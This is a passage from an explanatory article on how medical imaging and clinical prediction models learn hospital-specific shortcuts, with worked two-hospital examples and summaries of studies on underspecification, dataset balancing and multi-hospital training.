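Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random seed used for the last training stage. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two models had almost identical calibration for the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

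The researchers also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three network designs, each with five random starting points. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the same internal measure of accuracy. Doctors diagnose the injury from changes in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of routine tests, and at other times for patients who need closer monitoring.

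To test how much the models relied on these habits, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more from model to model. One model changed its predictions much more than another that differed only in its random starting point. The test is imperfect because kidney function varies over the day and the removed results also contained information about the patients' health. Still, how much a model relied on timing and test orders depended partly on chance.

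### Large prevalence gaps and difficult diagnoses

By the log-odds formula, a model gains more from using the hospital when the prevalence gap is larger or the diagnosis is harder. A larger gap moves the hospitals' starting points further apart. A harder diagnosis brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the image moves the prediction less from its starting point. The table below applies the best possible prediction to variations of the two-hospital example, each with 410 sick patients among 2,000. "Accuracy of the sign" means both the share of sick patients who have it and the share of healthy patients who don't.

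| Prevalence at A and B | Accuracy of the sign | Pooled AUC, sign only | Pooled AUC, sign and marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% and 20.5% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% and 11% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 40% and 1% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 40% and 1% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 40% and 1% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

If the sign is 95% accurate, the marker adds only 0.03 to the AUC, and a patient at B with the sign ranks above a patient at A without it. If the sign is 60% accurate, the marker adds 0.24. Recognising the hospital therefore raises a model's AUC more for a subtle disease than for an obvious one, even if the images carry the same artifacts.

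The theories of training mostly agree. In Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis, a stronger correlation raises both the minimum weight on the spurious feature and the time needed to unlearn it. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, large models did worse on their worst-performing group when a larger share of examples fit the correlation, and when the spurious feature was clearer relative to the real one. The result about clarity supports the prediction about difficult diagnoses only indirectly, because the simulations varied only the spurious feature's clarity. The pneumonia experiment with five different prevalence gaps supports the prediction about prevalence, at least for internal scores.

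But a very strong correlation can sometimes help a network learn the real feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it stop contributing much to training. With the log loss, each patient's effect on training is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. That difference is 0.01 for a patient whose correct diagnosis already has a probability of 99%, and 0.99 for a patient with the same prediction but the opposite diagnosis. One exception then counts as much as 99 patients who fit the pattern, which can be enough for a capable network to learn the real feature.

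This can only happen if the shortcut makes the network almost certain and the data still contain exceptions. The marker in the two-hospital example never makes the network that certain of pneumonia, because only 40% of hospital A's patients have the disease. Some early COVID-19 datasets took positive and negative patients from separate sources, so they contained no exceptions.

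## What happens to accuracy when the hospital changes

On new patients from hospitals A and B, the model from the two-hospital example has an AUC of 0.914. It predicts a risk of 72.7% for patients with both the marker and the cloudy patch, 14.3% for those with only the marker, 3.9% for those with only the patch, and 0.25% for those with neither. The model uses these same four values at every hospital. Depending on how the marker is related to pneumonia at a new hospital, it may rank patients as well as the patch allows, or worse than chance.

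### The two-hospital model in three new settings

In each setting below, the cloudy patch still appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, so a model that used only the patch would have an AUC of 0.80.

Suppose a new hospital puts A's marker on every X-ray, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 sick ones and 180 of the 900 healthy ones have the patch. The true risk for patients with the patch is 80/260, or 30.8%, but the model predicts 72.7%. For patients without it, the true risk is 2.7%, but the model predicts 14.3%. The AUC is 0.80, the same as within each training hospital.

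Doctors who act on the predicted risks would still order too many or too few scans. If they order a CT scan for anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they would scan all 1,000 patients, while correct risks would lead them to scan 260. At a hospital with the same prevalence but no markers, they would scan nobody, because the model's highest prediction there is 3.9%. They would miss all 100 patients with pneumonia, even though the AUC is again 0.80.

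A model that used only the patch would also make such errors, because it would have learned the pooled prevalence of 20.5%. It would give a risk of 50.8% to a patient whose true risk is 30.8%. When everyone at a hospital has the same marker, both models rank patients equally well, but both start from the wrong prevalence. Developers can correct this with a simple formula if they know the local prevalence.

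Recalibration cannot restore the ranking if the marker varies between patients. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have the marker, regardless of disease, because technicians use it only when they have one to hand. The model scores any marked patient above any unmarked one, even if only the unmarked patient has the patch. When a random sick patient is paired with a random healthy one, half of the pairs have the marker on both X-rays or on neither. The ranking of these pairs depends on the patch, and their AUC is 0.80. In a quarter of the pairs, only the sick patient has the marker, and the model always ranks the pair correctly. In the remaining quarter, only the healthy patient has it, and the model is always wrong. The overall AUC is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25, or 0.65.

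The link can also reverse. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia ward stops using markers and its outpatient clinic starts. Of 1,000 patients with the marker, 1% now have pneumonia, compared with 40% of 1,000 patients without it. That makes 410 sick and 1,590 healthy patients, who form 651,900 pairs:

| Who has the marker | Number of pairs | Score for these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both patients | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | 0.80 |
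| Neither patient | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | 0.80 |
| Only the sick patient | 10 × 600 = 6,000 | 1 |
| Only the healthy patient | 400 × 990 = 396,000 | 0 |

The AUC is (0.80 × 249,900 + 6,000) / 651,900, or about 0.32. The last two counts are reversed at the training hospitals, where only the sick patient has the marker in 396,000 pairs and only the healthy patient has it in 6,000, so the same model's AUC there is 0.914.

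The AUC is 0.80 in every setting, including the reversed one, when measured only among patients with the marker or only among patients without it. A drop from 0.914 to 0.80 at a single new hospital therefore doesn't mean the model has become worse at reading lungs.

### An artifact that was not in the training data

The training data determine how the model should treat X-rays with A's marker and X-rays with no marker, but not how it should treat a round marker from a third hospital. One network might have learned to look for anything bright in the corner, and another for the exact shape of A's letter. Their predictions agree on every X-ray from A and B. But for an X-ray with the round marker and a cloudy patch, the first network predicts a risk of 72.7% and the second predicts 3.9%.

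Traces that vary by degree have the same problem. Say image contrast is 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B, and the network adds 4.19 to the log-odds of pneumonia for each unit of contrast, which matches the difference in prevalence. If a new scanner produces images with a contrast of 2, the network gives even a patient without the patch a risk of 92%. A network whose response levels off above 1 would fit the training data equally well but give that patient a risk of 14%.

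D'Amour and colleagues trained retinal models whose calibration diverged on images from an unfamiliar camera. They also ran a larger test with everyday photographs, using 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

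Pretraining on much more data helped, but it didn't make the networks behave alike. Thirty larger networks, pretrained on a huge collection of photographs, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated copies. When the researchers changed the contrast, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. These were artificial distortions, not hospital artifacts, though scanners also differ in resolution and contrast.

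Random variation of this kind also makes it harder to compare products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports simulated comparisons of medical imaging models in which variation of about 1% between random seeds substantially increased the evidence needed to show that one model is better than another. If two models' internal scores differ only slightly, a hospital learns little from them about which will work better on its own scanner.

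### When ignoring the image gives better predictions

A model can rank patients better than chance and still give less accurate probabilities than a rule that ignores the image and assigns every patient the overall prevalence. One way to check is to compare their average log loss.

| Setting | AUC | Log loss of the model | Log loss of ignoring the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
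| Marker on every X-ray, prevalence 10% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Marker unrelated to pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Link reversed | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The model beats the rule only at the training hospitals. When the marker is unrelated to pneumonia, for example, half of the sick patients have no marker. The model gives each of them a risk of 3.9% or less, and log loss penalises such errors heavily.

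Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even to the best possible predictor for the training data. Their examples use normal distributions, which allow exact calculations. In the simplest one, y is the severity of a disease, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the image provides two measurements:

sign = y + noise

artifact = a · y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. Only the number a, which describes the link between nuisance and disease, changes from one environment to another.

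In training, a is 1, so both measurements are equally informative. The best prediction is their sum divided by three, with a mean squared error of 1/3. At a hospital where a is −1, the artifact decreases as the disease gets worse. Adding the measurements then cancels y, so the prediction is only noise. A patient with a severity of 2 would have a sign of about 2 and an artifact of about −2, so the prediction would be near 0. The mean squared error rises to 1.22, compared with 1 for predicting 0 for every patient, and the average log loss is 0.78 higher than it would be if the predictor ignored the image. A predictor that used only the sign would have a mean squared error of 1/2 in both cases.

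The paper's main example is harder because disease and nuisance both affect each measurement, as when a contrast setting changes how cloudy the lungs look. One measurement is y − z plus noise and the other is y + z plus noise. The best predictor for a = 1 again does worse than ignoring the image when a = −1. Puli and colleagues calculate that its log loss is about 1.6 higher, but they treat the noise in the two measurements as independent even though z contributes to both. Accounting for this shared noise reduces the difference to about 0.8, so the predictor still does worse.

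Mixed measurements can reduce accuracy at a new hospital even if the nuisance was unrelated to the disease in training. The best predictor for a = 0 relies on y − z rising with severity. But when a is greater than 1, z rises faster than y, so y − z falls as the disease gets worse. This predictor also does worse than one that ignores the image if the link between nuisance and disease at the new hospital is strong enough in either direction, for example if a is 6 or −3.

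The same researchers combined two public collections of real X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC, so that 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones came from CheXpert. They reversed these proportions in the test images. Half of the patients in each set had pneumonia, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over ten runs, models trained in the standard way averaged 89% accuracy on unseen images with the original proportions and 37% on the reversed ones.

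The accuracy of a network that recognised only the source would have fallen from 90% to 10%. This did happen in a companion experiment with coloured digits, where a network trained in the standard way relied on colour instead of shape. The X-ray networks probably also used some real signs of pneumonia. The researchers had shrunk the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, which left little detail, so the fall could be smaller at full resolution.

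### Strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis

Reversing a link shows how bad the damage can get, but not how strong a link must be before it does any. To find out, researchers vary the link in the training data and keep the test data the same. They measure its strength with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

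V = √( χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

M is the number of images, |Y| is the number of possible labels, and |H| is the number of hospitals. For each combination of hospital and label, O is the observed number of images, and E is the number expected if hospital and label were unrelated.

In the two-hospital example, each hospital would have 205 sick and 795 healthy patients if hospital and label were unrelated. Hospital A actually has 400 and 600, and B has 10 and 990, so every count is off by 195. This makes χ² about 467 and V = √(467/2,000), or 0.48. The reversed setting has the same V because the formula squares the differences. V measures how strongly the hospital predicts the label, but not whether the link runs in the same direction at the next hospital.

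In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with six pathology foundation models. They used four collections of tissue slides, each from two medical centres. The tasks were to tell malignant from benign skin tumours, find cancer in lymph nodes, distinguish between two types of breast cancer, and distinguish between two types of lung cancer. A smaller trained network, called an aggregator, combined the representations of a slide's patches into one prediction.

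The researchers trained classifiers with V at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the same number of slides each time. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were unrelated, so a classifier that had learned only to recognise the centre would do no better than guessing. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two classes' accuracies, and repeated each setting with ten random training samples.

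Balanced accuracy generally fell as V rose. To summarise each curve, Carretero and colleagues calculated the area under it, which they call the AUCC (Area Under the Cramér's V Curve). A classifier that guesses at every V gets 50. These are the scores with ABMIL, the better of the two aggregators on average:

| Foundation model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
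| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on images paired with text, did much better than the others on breast and lung cancer. On skin tumours, all six models did fairly well. How much accuracy a foundation model loses depends on the diagnosis as well as on the model. The breast result is less certain than the others because only 39 slides showed the rarer type of cancer.

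The AUCC combines how accurate a classifier is overall with how much its accuracy changes as V rises, which a hospital would want to know separately. A classifier that is 70% accurate at every V scores 70, and so does one that falls steadily from 90% to 50%. KEEP's 54.8 on lymph nodes could mean that its classifier became less accurate as the link grew stronger or that it never learned the task well, and only the full curve can show which.

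Carretero and colleagues also tried to repair the representations with ComBat, a method first developed for gene-expression data. It estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the numbers in a representation, then removes these effects while trying to preserve biological differences. Across 48 comparisons, covering six foundation models, two aggregators and four datasets, ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It helped in nine of the twelve lymph-node comparisons but hurt in eleven of the twelve breast-cancer comparisons, once by 8.5 points.

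A likely reason is that centres can differ because their patients differ. In the two-hospital example, 44% of X-rays from A show the cloudy patch, compared with 21% from B, and the whole difference comes from pneumonia. Making the two averages equal would remove part of the real signal. ComBat tries to avoid this, but the closer V is to 1, the harder it is to tell from the data which differences come from the hospital and which from the disease. Ebbert and Della Corte report that on PathoROB, too, combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

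### Predicting the loss from a representation

Grisi and colleagues turned their comparison of distances into a score for each tissue patch, the robustness margin. If d_class is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and d_centre the average distance to the five nearest of a different class from the same centre, the margin is

(d_centre − d_class) / (d_centre + d_class).

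The margin is positive when patches of the same class are closer, and negative when patches from the same centre are closer. For instance, if d_class is 0.2 and d_centre is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Virchow2 and CONCH, the two best of the 20 pathology models, had a median margin of 0.2 on the Camelyon lymph-node data. Thirteen models had a positive median. Hibou-L had the lowest, −0.44, so for a typical patch, the nearest patches of the wrong class from its own centre were less than half as far away as the nearest patches of the right class from another centre.

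A model with a good median margin can still have many vulnerable patches. Among the tenth of patches with the lowest margins, the average margin was −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. All 20 models had a negative average in this lowest tenth on Camelyon and two other datasets, including one of oesophageal tissue where every model's median was positive. The study leaves open whether these patches come disproportionately from certain kinds of patient.

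The rank correlation between a model's median margin and how well its accuracy held up ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 at centres represented in the training data, but from 0.64 to 0.85 at new centres. Grisi and colleagues expected this drop, because a new centre differs in other ways that affect accuracy even if a classifier doesn't use the shortcut.

The margin is not much better for ranking models than simply measuring how accurately a nearest-neighbour vote can identify the centre. On Camelyon, the higher that accuracy, the lower the model's median margin, with a rank correlation of −0.94 across 20 models. A recognisable centre was therefore a good warning sign in these models, though not proof of a shortcut. The margin also gives a value for each patch, so developers can look for the cases most at risk. Both measures require developers to know which centre each patch came from.

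The researchers also tested four models that represent whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. A biopsy's centre could be identified almost perfectly from each model's representations. Only PRISM had a positive median margin (0.26), although MOOZY identified cancer slightly more accurately. Four models are too few to show much about how well the margin predicts losses for whole slides.

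### Measures that reveal the harm and measures that hide it

Ordinary accuracy can make a serious failure look mild. Suppose doctors diagnose pneumonia whenever the two-hospital model predicts a risk above 50%. They will then diagnose only patients who have both the marker and the patch.

| Setting | Accuracy | Pneumonia patients found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 90% | 78% | 85% |
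| Marker unrelated to pneumonia | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Link reversed | 70% | 2% | 45% |

When the link reverses, the model finds only 8 of the 410 patients with pneumonia, but it still classifies about 70% of all patients correctly because most are healthy. Labeling every patient healthy would give 79.5% accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the sick and the healthy, so it shows that the model has become worse than guessing.

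The way researchers calculate a drop in accuracy can also hide its size. PathoROB divides the loss by the original accuracy. Grisi and colleagues point out that a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both count as a loss of about 17% by this method. In a task with two classes, the first classifier has lost all of its advantage over guessing, while the second has lost about a third. Grisi and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the original accuracy minus 50 percentage points. The choice mattered for Prov-GigaPath, one of the whole-slide models, on biopsies from an unfamiliar centre. Its balanced accuracy there was only 54.8% before the researchers introduced any shortcut, so its average loss was 1.2% by PathoROB's method and 10.7% by theirs.

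No measure helps if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast MRI scans, networks trained on data that linked the label to the strength of the scanner's magnet soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation data but stayed around 50% on test data. When the label was linked to ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery instead, test accuracy remained above 70%.

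Models with good balanced accuracy can also differ widely in how much they depend on the centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that extra training raised Phikon-v2's robustness index on Camelyon from 0.023 to 0.775, but its balanced accuracy only from 95.5% to 96.5%.

Worst-group accuracy can expose the problem before the model is used outside its training hospitals. Here, the groups are defined by hospital and disease status. With the 50% threshold, the two-hospital model correctly classifies 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy at A, and all of the healthy at B. But it misses every pneumonia patient at B, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, even though its overall accuracy is 90%. Only ten of the 2,000 patients are in that group, and a real test set might contain too few to give a reliable figure.

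## When adding or balancing hospitals helps and when it harms

The two-hospital model has a worst-group accuracy of 0% because of data that its developers might have added to improve it. Suppose they start with hospital A's 1,000 patients. Within A the marker is no help, so a model has to rely on the cloudy patch. If this model also ignores the missing marker at B, it classifies 80% of each group correctly at both hospitals. The developers then add B's 1,000 patients and train again. With a 50% threshold, accuracy changes as follows:

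| Group | Trained on A | Trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick at A | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy at B | 80% | 100% |
| Healthy at A | 80% | 80% |
| Sick at B | 80% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the only group that loses is from B, the hospital that supplied the extra data.

### Adding a second collection of X-rays

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens with real X-rays. The study used four public collections: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest, from Spain (100,000). The nine labels were seven diseases or findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, plus "any of these" and "no finding".

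For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single collection and another on the same collection plus a second one. They tested both networks on unseen patients from both collections. They made 108 comparisons, covering four starting collections, three possible additions to each and nine labels, and ran each comparison with three random seeds. The design favours adding data, because the added collection also supplies two of the four test groups.

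Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). It fell in 51% when the number of training images stayed the same, so part of the benefit of adding a second collection came from having more images.

To find out whether shortcuts were responsible, Compton and colleagues considered a rule that predicts disease for everyone at the hospital with the higher prevalence and for nobody at the other. This rule is right about sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second (the first two rows of the table above), and wrong about everyone else (the last two rows). A network that has learned this shortcut should gain accuracy among the patients the rule gets right and lose it among the others, whereas one that has become better at recognising disease should not lose accuracy in any group. The shortcut pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 harmed cases. In 44 of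 the 47, the worst group was one that the rule gets wrong.

Adding a hospital with little disease could also make a network less likely to diagnose disease in any patient. But that would lower accuracy among the sick and raise it among the healthy at both hospitals, so it doesn't easily explain the 37 cases. This shift may still have contributed to the losses, because worst-group accuracy depends on both the decision threshold and how well a network ranks patients. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%.

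The harm tended to be greater when disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. A regression on the log ratio of the two prevalences, with a separate slope for each label, gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. Adding NIH, where only 1.3% of images showed pneumonia, did the most harm, lowering worst-group accuracy in 16 of 27 cases.

Whether adding data helped also depended on the diagnosis. It almost always helped with an enlarged heart, even though the prevalence of that label ranged from 2.5% to 17% across the collections. It rarely helped with pneumonia, which ranged from 1.3% to 6.8%. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a network gains less from knowing the hospital, as the log-odds formula predicts. They also point out that the collections may have defined some labels differently.

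### Hospital traces in an 8-by-8-pixel crop

Compton and colleagues also trained networks to identify which collection an X-ray came from using only a small square from the centre of the image, enlarged to the usual input size. With four collections to choose from, accuracy was 99.4% for squares of 128 by 128 pixels and 73.0% for squares of 8 by 8, compared with 25% for guessing. Even with the 8-by-8 squares, the networks could separate MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. Squares this small show hardly any anatomy and are far from any corner marker.

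The disease networks also retained this information. A simple classifier could use their representations to tell the collections apart almost perfectly, even when the network had been trained on neither of the two collections. A classifier using the same representations to predict the disease was only 70% to 80% accurate. The hospital information was spread over many numbers in the representation, so deleting a few would not have removed it.

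### Balancing by discarding or weighting patients

Balancing makes the disease equally common at all the training hospitals, so that the hospital alone no longer predicts the label. The simplest way to do this is to discard patients. Compton and colleagues kept the collection with the higher prevalence whole and removed disease-free patients from the other until the two prevalences matched. In the two-hospital example, we keep all ten sick patients at B but only 15 of the 990 healthy ones, which raises B's prevalence to 40%, the same as A's. This leaves 1,000 patients from A and 25 from B.

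Weighting keeps every patient in the training data and gives each one the weight p(y)/p(y | z), the overall frequency of the patient's label divided by its frequency at the patient's hospital. Puli and colleagues derive this weight from the definition of independence. A patient with label y at hospital z appears in the training data with probability p(z) · p(y | z). Multiplying by the weight gives p(z) · p(y), the probability if hospital and label were independent. Weighting does not change the distribution of X-rays for a given hospital and label.

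| Patients | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick at A | 400 | 0.205 / 0.40 = 0.51 | 205 |
| Healthy at A | 600 | 0.795 / 0.60 = 1.33 | 795 |
| Sick at B | 10 | 0.205 / 0.01 = 20.5 | 205 |
| Healthy at B | 990 | 0.795 / 0.99 = 0.80 | 795 |

Pneumonia now accounts for 20.5% of the weight at each hospital. But the ten sick patients at B together count as much as the 400 at A, so anything unusual about them has a large effect.

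Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many pneumonia patients have the cloudy patch. The true figure is 80%, so about eight of the ten at B should have it, but by chance six or fewer will have it about 12% of the time. If six have it, the weighted estimate is 70%, while the unweighted estimate is still 79.5%. Weighting raises the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance deviations, from 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points. By the formula for the effective number of patients, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the weighted estimate from 410 pneumonia patients is only as stable as one from 39 equally weighted patients.

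A wrong label for one sick patient at B also does as much damage as 40 wrong labels at A. Finding more pneumonia patients at B would help much more than finding more at A. If B had none, the formula would divide by zero. This is why balancing could not have repaired the early COVID-19 datasets.

### What balancing achieved

Adding a second collection did harm in 47 cases. Balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of them, and in 33 of those it also did better than the original collection alone. In the other 14 of the 47, the developers would have done at least as well with only the original collection.

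Balancing can also undo the benefits of extra data. In 26 of the 61 cases where adding a collection had helped, balancing made the result worse, probably because it discarded so many patients. When Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets of equal size, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all cases, compared with 27% before.

The overall effect was still favourable. The table shows how often worst-group accuracy was lower than with the original collection alone, out of 27 cases for each added collection:

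| Added collection | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 16 | 6 |
| PadChest | 12 | 4 |
| CheXpert | 10 | 8 |
| MIMIC | 9 | 3 |

Balancing helped most when the two prevalences were far apart, whichever was higher. The gains predicted by a regression on the size of the gap had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual gains. All of these results come from balancing by discarding patients. Compton and colleagues did not test weighting, but they cite earlier work in which it performed about as well after careful tuning.

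Balancing also works well for text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 training methods on datasets that included clinical notes, and found that removing the link between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. In one case they describe, a site selects notes that are likely to mention substance abuse, then switches to ordinary notes after the model is deployed. A model that has learned to expect such mentions from this site will then overestimate how common they are. In their tests, the sources stay the same and only the link between source and label changes, so the results don't show what happens at an unfamiliar hospital.

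### Why balancing can fail

Balancing makes hospital and disease independent in the dataset as a whole, but they can still be related among patients whose images look the same. Suppose an X-ray shows only a cloudiness score. Pneumonia adds one point, and so does hospital A's high-contrast scanner. Sick patients at A score 2, healthy patients at A and sick patients at B both score 1, and healthy patients at B score 0.

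In the weighted data, the patients who score 1 are healthy patients from A with a total weight of 795 and sick patients from B with a total weight of 205, so the best prediction for them is a 20.5% risk. With a 50% threshold, the model misses every sick patient at B, just as it did before balancing. A doctor who knew the hospital could diagnose all of these patients correctly, because those at A are healthy and those at B have pneumonia.

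If the X-rays from A also had the marker, the model could identify the hospital and subtract the scanner's extra point. Balancing is therefore more likely to fail when a trace of the hospital is mixed with the signs of disease and the image doesn't fully reveal which hospital it came from. Compton and colleagues found weak evidence for this, based on only one label. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was also hardest to identify from the representations of networks trained on that label (93% accuracy, compared with 99%).

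The same problem arises in Puli and colleagues' example with the measurements y − z and y + z. Adding them in equal parts would cancel the nuisance z. But the second measurement is less noisy, so the best predictor for balanced data gives it more weight, and part of z remains in the prediction. Some training methods therefore add a constraint to balancing.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested several causal graphs with images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and the colour of a noisy band at the top served as the nuisance. They measured worst-group accuracy on data in which the nuisance and the answer were unrelated:

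| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer, no balancing | 38% |
| Colour linked to the answer, balanced | 84% |
| A second linked clue, balanced only for colour | 56% |
| Colour depends on both nuisance and answer, balanced | 0% |

The second row corresponds to the basic hospital graph, in which the artifact and the signs of disease are separate parts of the image. Schrouff and colleagues prove that under this graph, the best model for balanced data performs equally well however the link changes, and that no other model does better across those changes. The last row resembles the case of the scanner that makes lungs look cloudier.

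Balancing hospitals can leave other spurious clues in the data. Making pneumonia equally common at hospitals A and B doesn't make it equally common across the wards within each hospital. If A's portable machines still take most of its pneumonia X-rays, a model can use the traces those machines leave in the images. Developers can only balance for the nuisance variables they have recorded.

### Training on many hospitals

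Pooling data from many hospitals has worked better in studies of intensive care. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained a model on data from many American hospitals in the eICU database. The model transferred well to other hospitals, even compared with one retrained on each hospital's own data.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis using data on 334,812 stays from four sources in the United States and Europe. The AUC of a model trained on one source fell by as much as 0.21 when the model was tested on another. A model trained on three sources usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on just one of those three. This is useful because developers don't know in advance which single source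 will work best at a new hospital.

These findings are compatible with those of Compton and colleagues, who evaluated fixed yes-or-no decisions at the two training hospitals, whereas the intensive-care studies mostly measured AUC at outside hospitals. Like the two-hospital model, a pooled model can rank a new hospital's patients well and still base its risk estimates on the wrong prevalence. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that their pooled models often overestimated risk. The pooled model in the pneumonia study also ranked outside patients better than either single-hospital model.

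Training on a variety of hospitals probably helps because a pattern that holds at several hospitals is more likely to hold at the next. Rockenschaub and colleagues add that among the 208 hospitals in eICU, almost every hospital may resemble at least one of the others. But a model trained on many hospitals can still learn a separate prevalence for each one it recognises, so better transfer doesn't prove the model has stopped using the shortcut.

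The benefit also depends on how much local data a hospital has. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied 400,000 patients in nine databases. They measured the value of outside data as the number of local patients needed to train an equally good model from scratch. For five of the six main databases, this was about 1,500 to 15,000 patients. With very few local patients, it was best to use the outside model unchanged, and with more, to adjust it to the local data. Beyond about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, outside data added nothing.

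More recent results are similar. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems, whose records experts had converted to a common format. Pooling data from all three raised the average AUC by only 0.002 to 0.013 over training on a system's own full dataset, depending on the type of model. Models trained only on local data became competitive with multi-site models after about 3,000 patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with an American database and also found that outside data helped only where local data were scarce or unavailable.

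Much larger datasets may offer more to hospitals with little data of their own. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) describes a model trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. It outperformed conventional models in tests that included unseen hospitals. But Londschien and colleagues cite a finding from this project that quadrupling the outside data improves performance only about as much as doubling the local data.

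The type of outside patients can matter more than their number. In Londschien's study, the main databases, which mostly cover adults, helped a Chinese children's hospital predict two blood values only about as much as data from 100 local patients would. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found large differences even among 12 American hospitals in eICU. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC for predicting death by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

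Shen and colleagues then tried to choose suitable hospitals in advance. They trained a classifier to distinguish two hospitals' records and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier performed poorly. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Across all pairs, however, this measure had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model transferred. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals also reduced accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup of patients from 75% to 50%, although the subgroups were small.

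Adding hospitals helps least when the outcome depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive or routine care. The models had done very well on data from many institutions but did much worse at a single hospital. Models built by the same method from that hospital's own records performed excellently there. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on the hospital's free beds, staffing and rules, and other hospitals' records contain no information about these.

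## How to test whether a model relies on hospital artifacts

In the two-hospital example, we can see from the model's four predicted risks that it relies on the marker. Nobody can read a real network this way, so developers have to infer reliance from experiments. The weakest tests show only that the data contain a shortcut the model could use. Stronger tests show that the model's predictions change with the artifact, or that its accuracy falls when the artifact is no longer predictive.

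### Predicting the disease from the hospital alone

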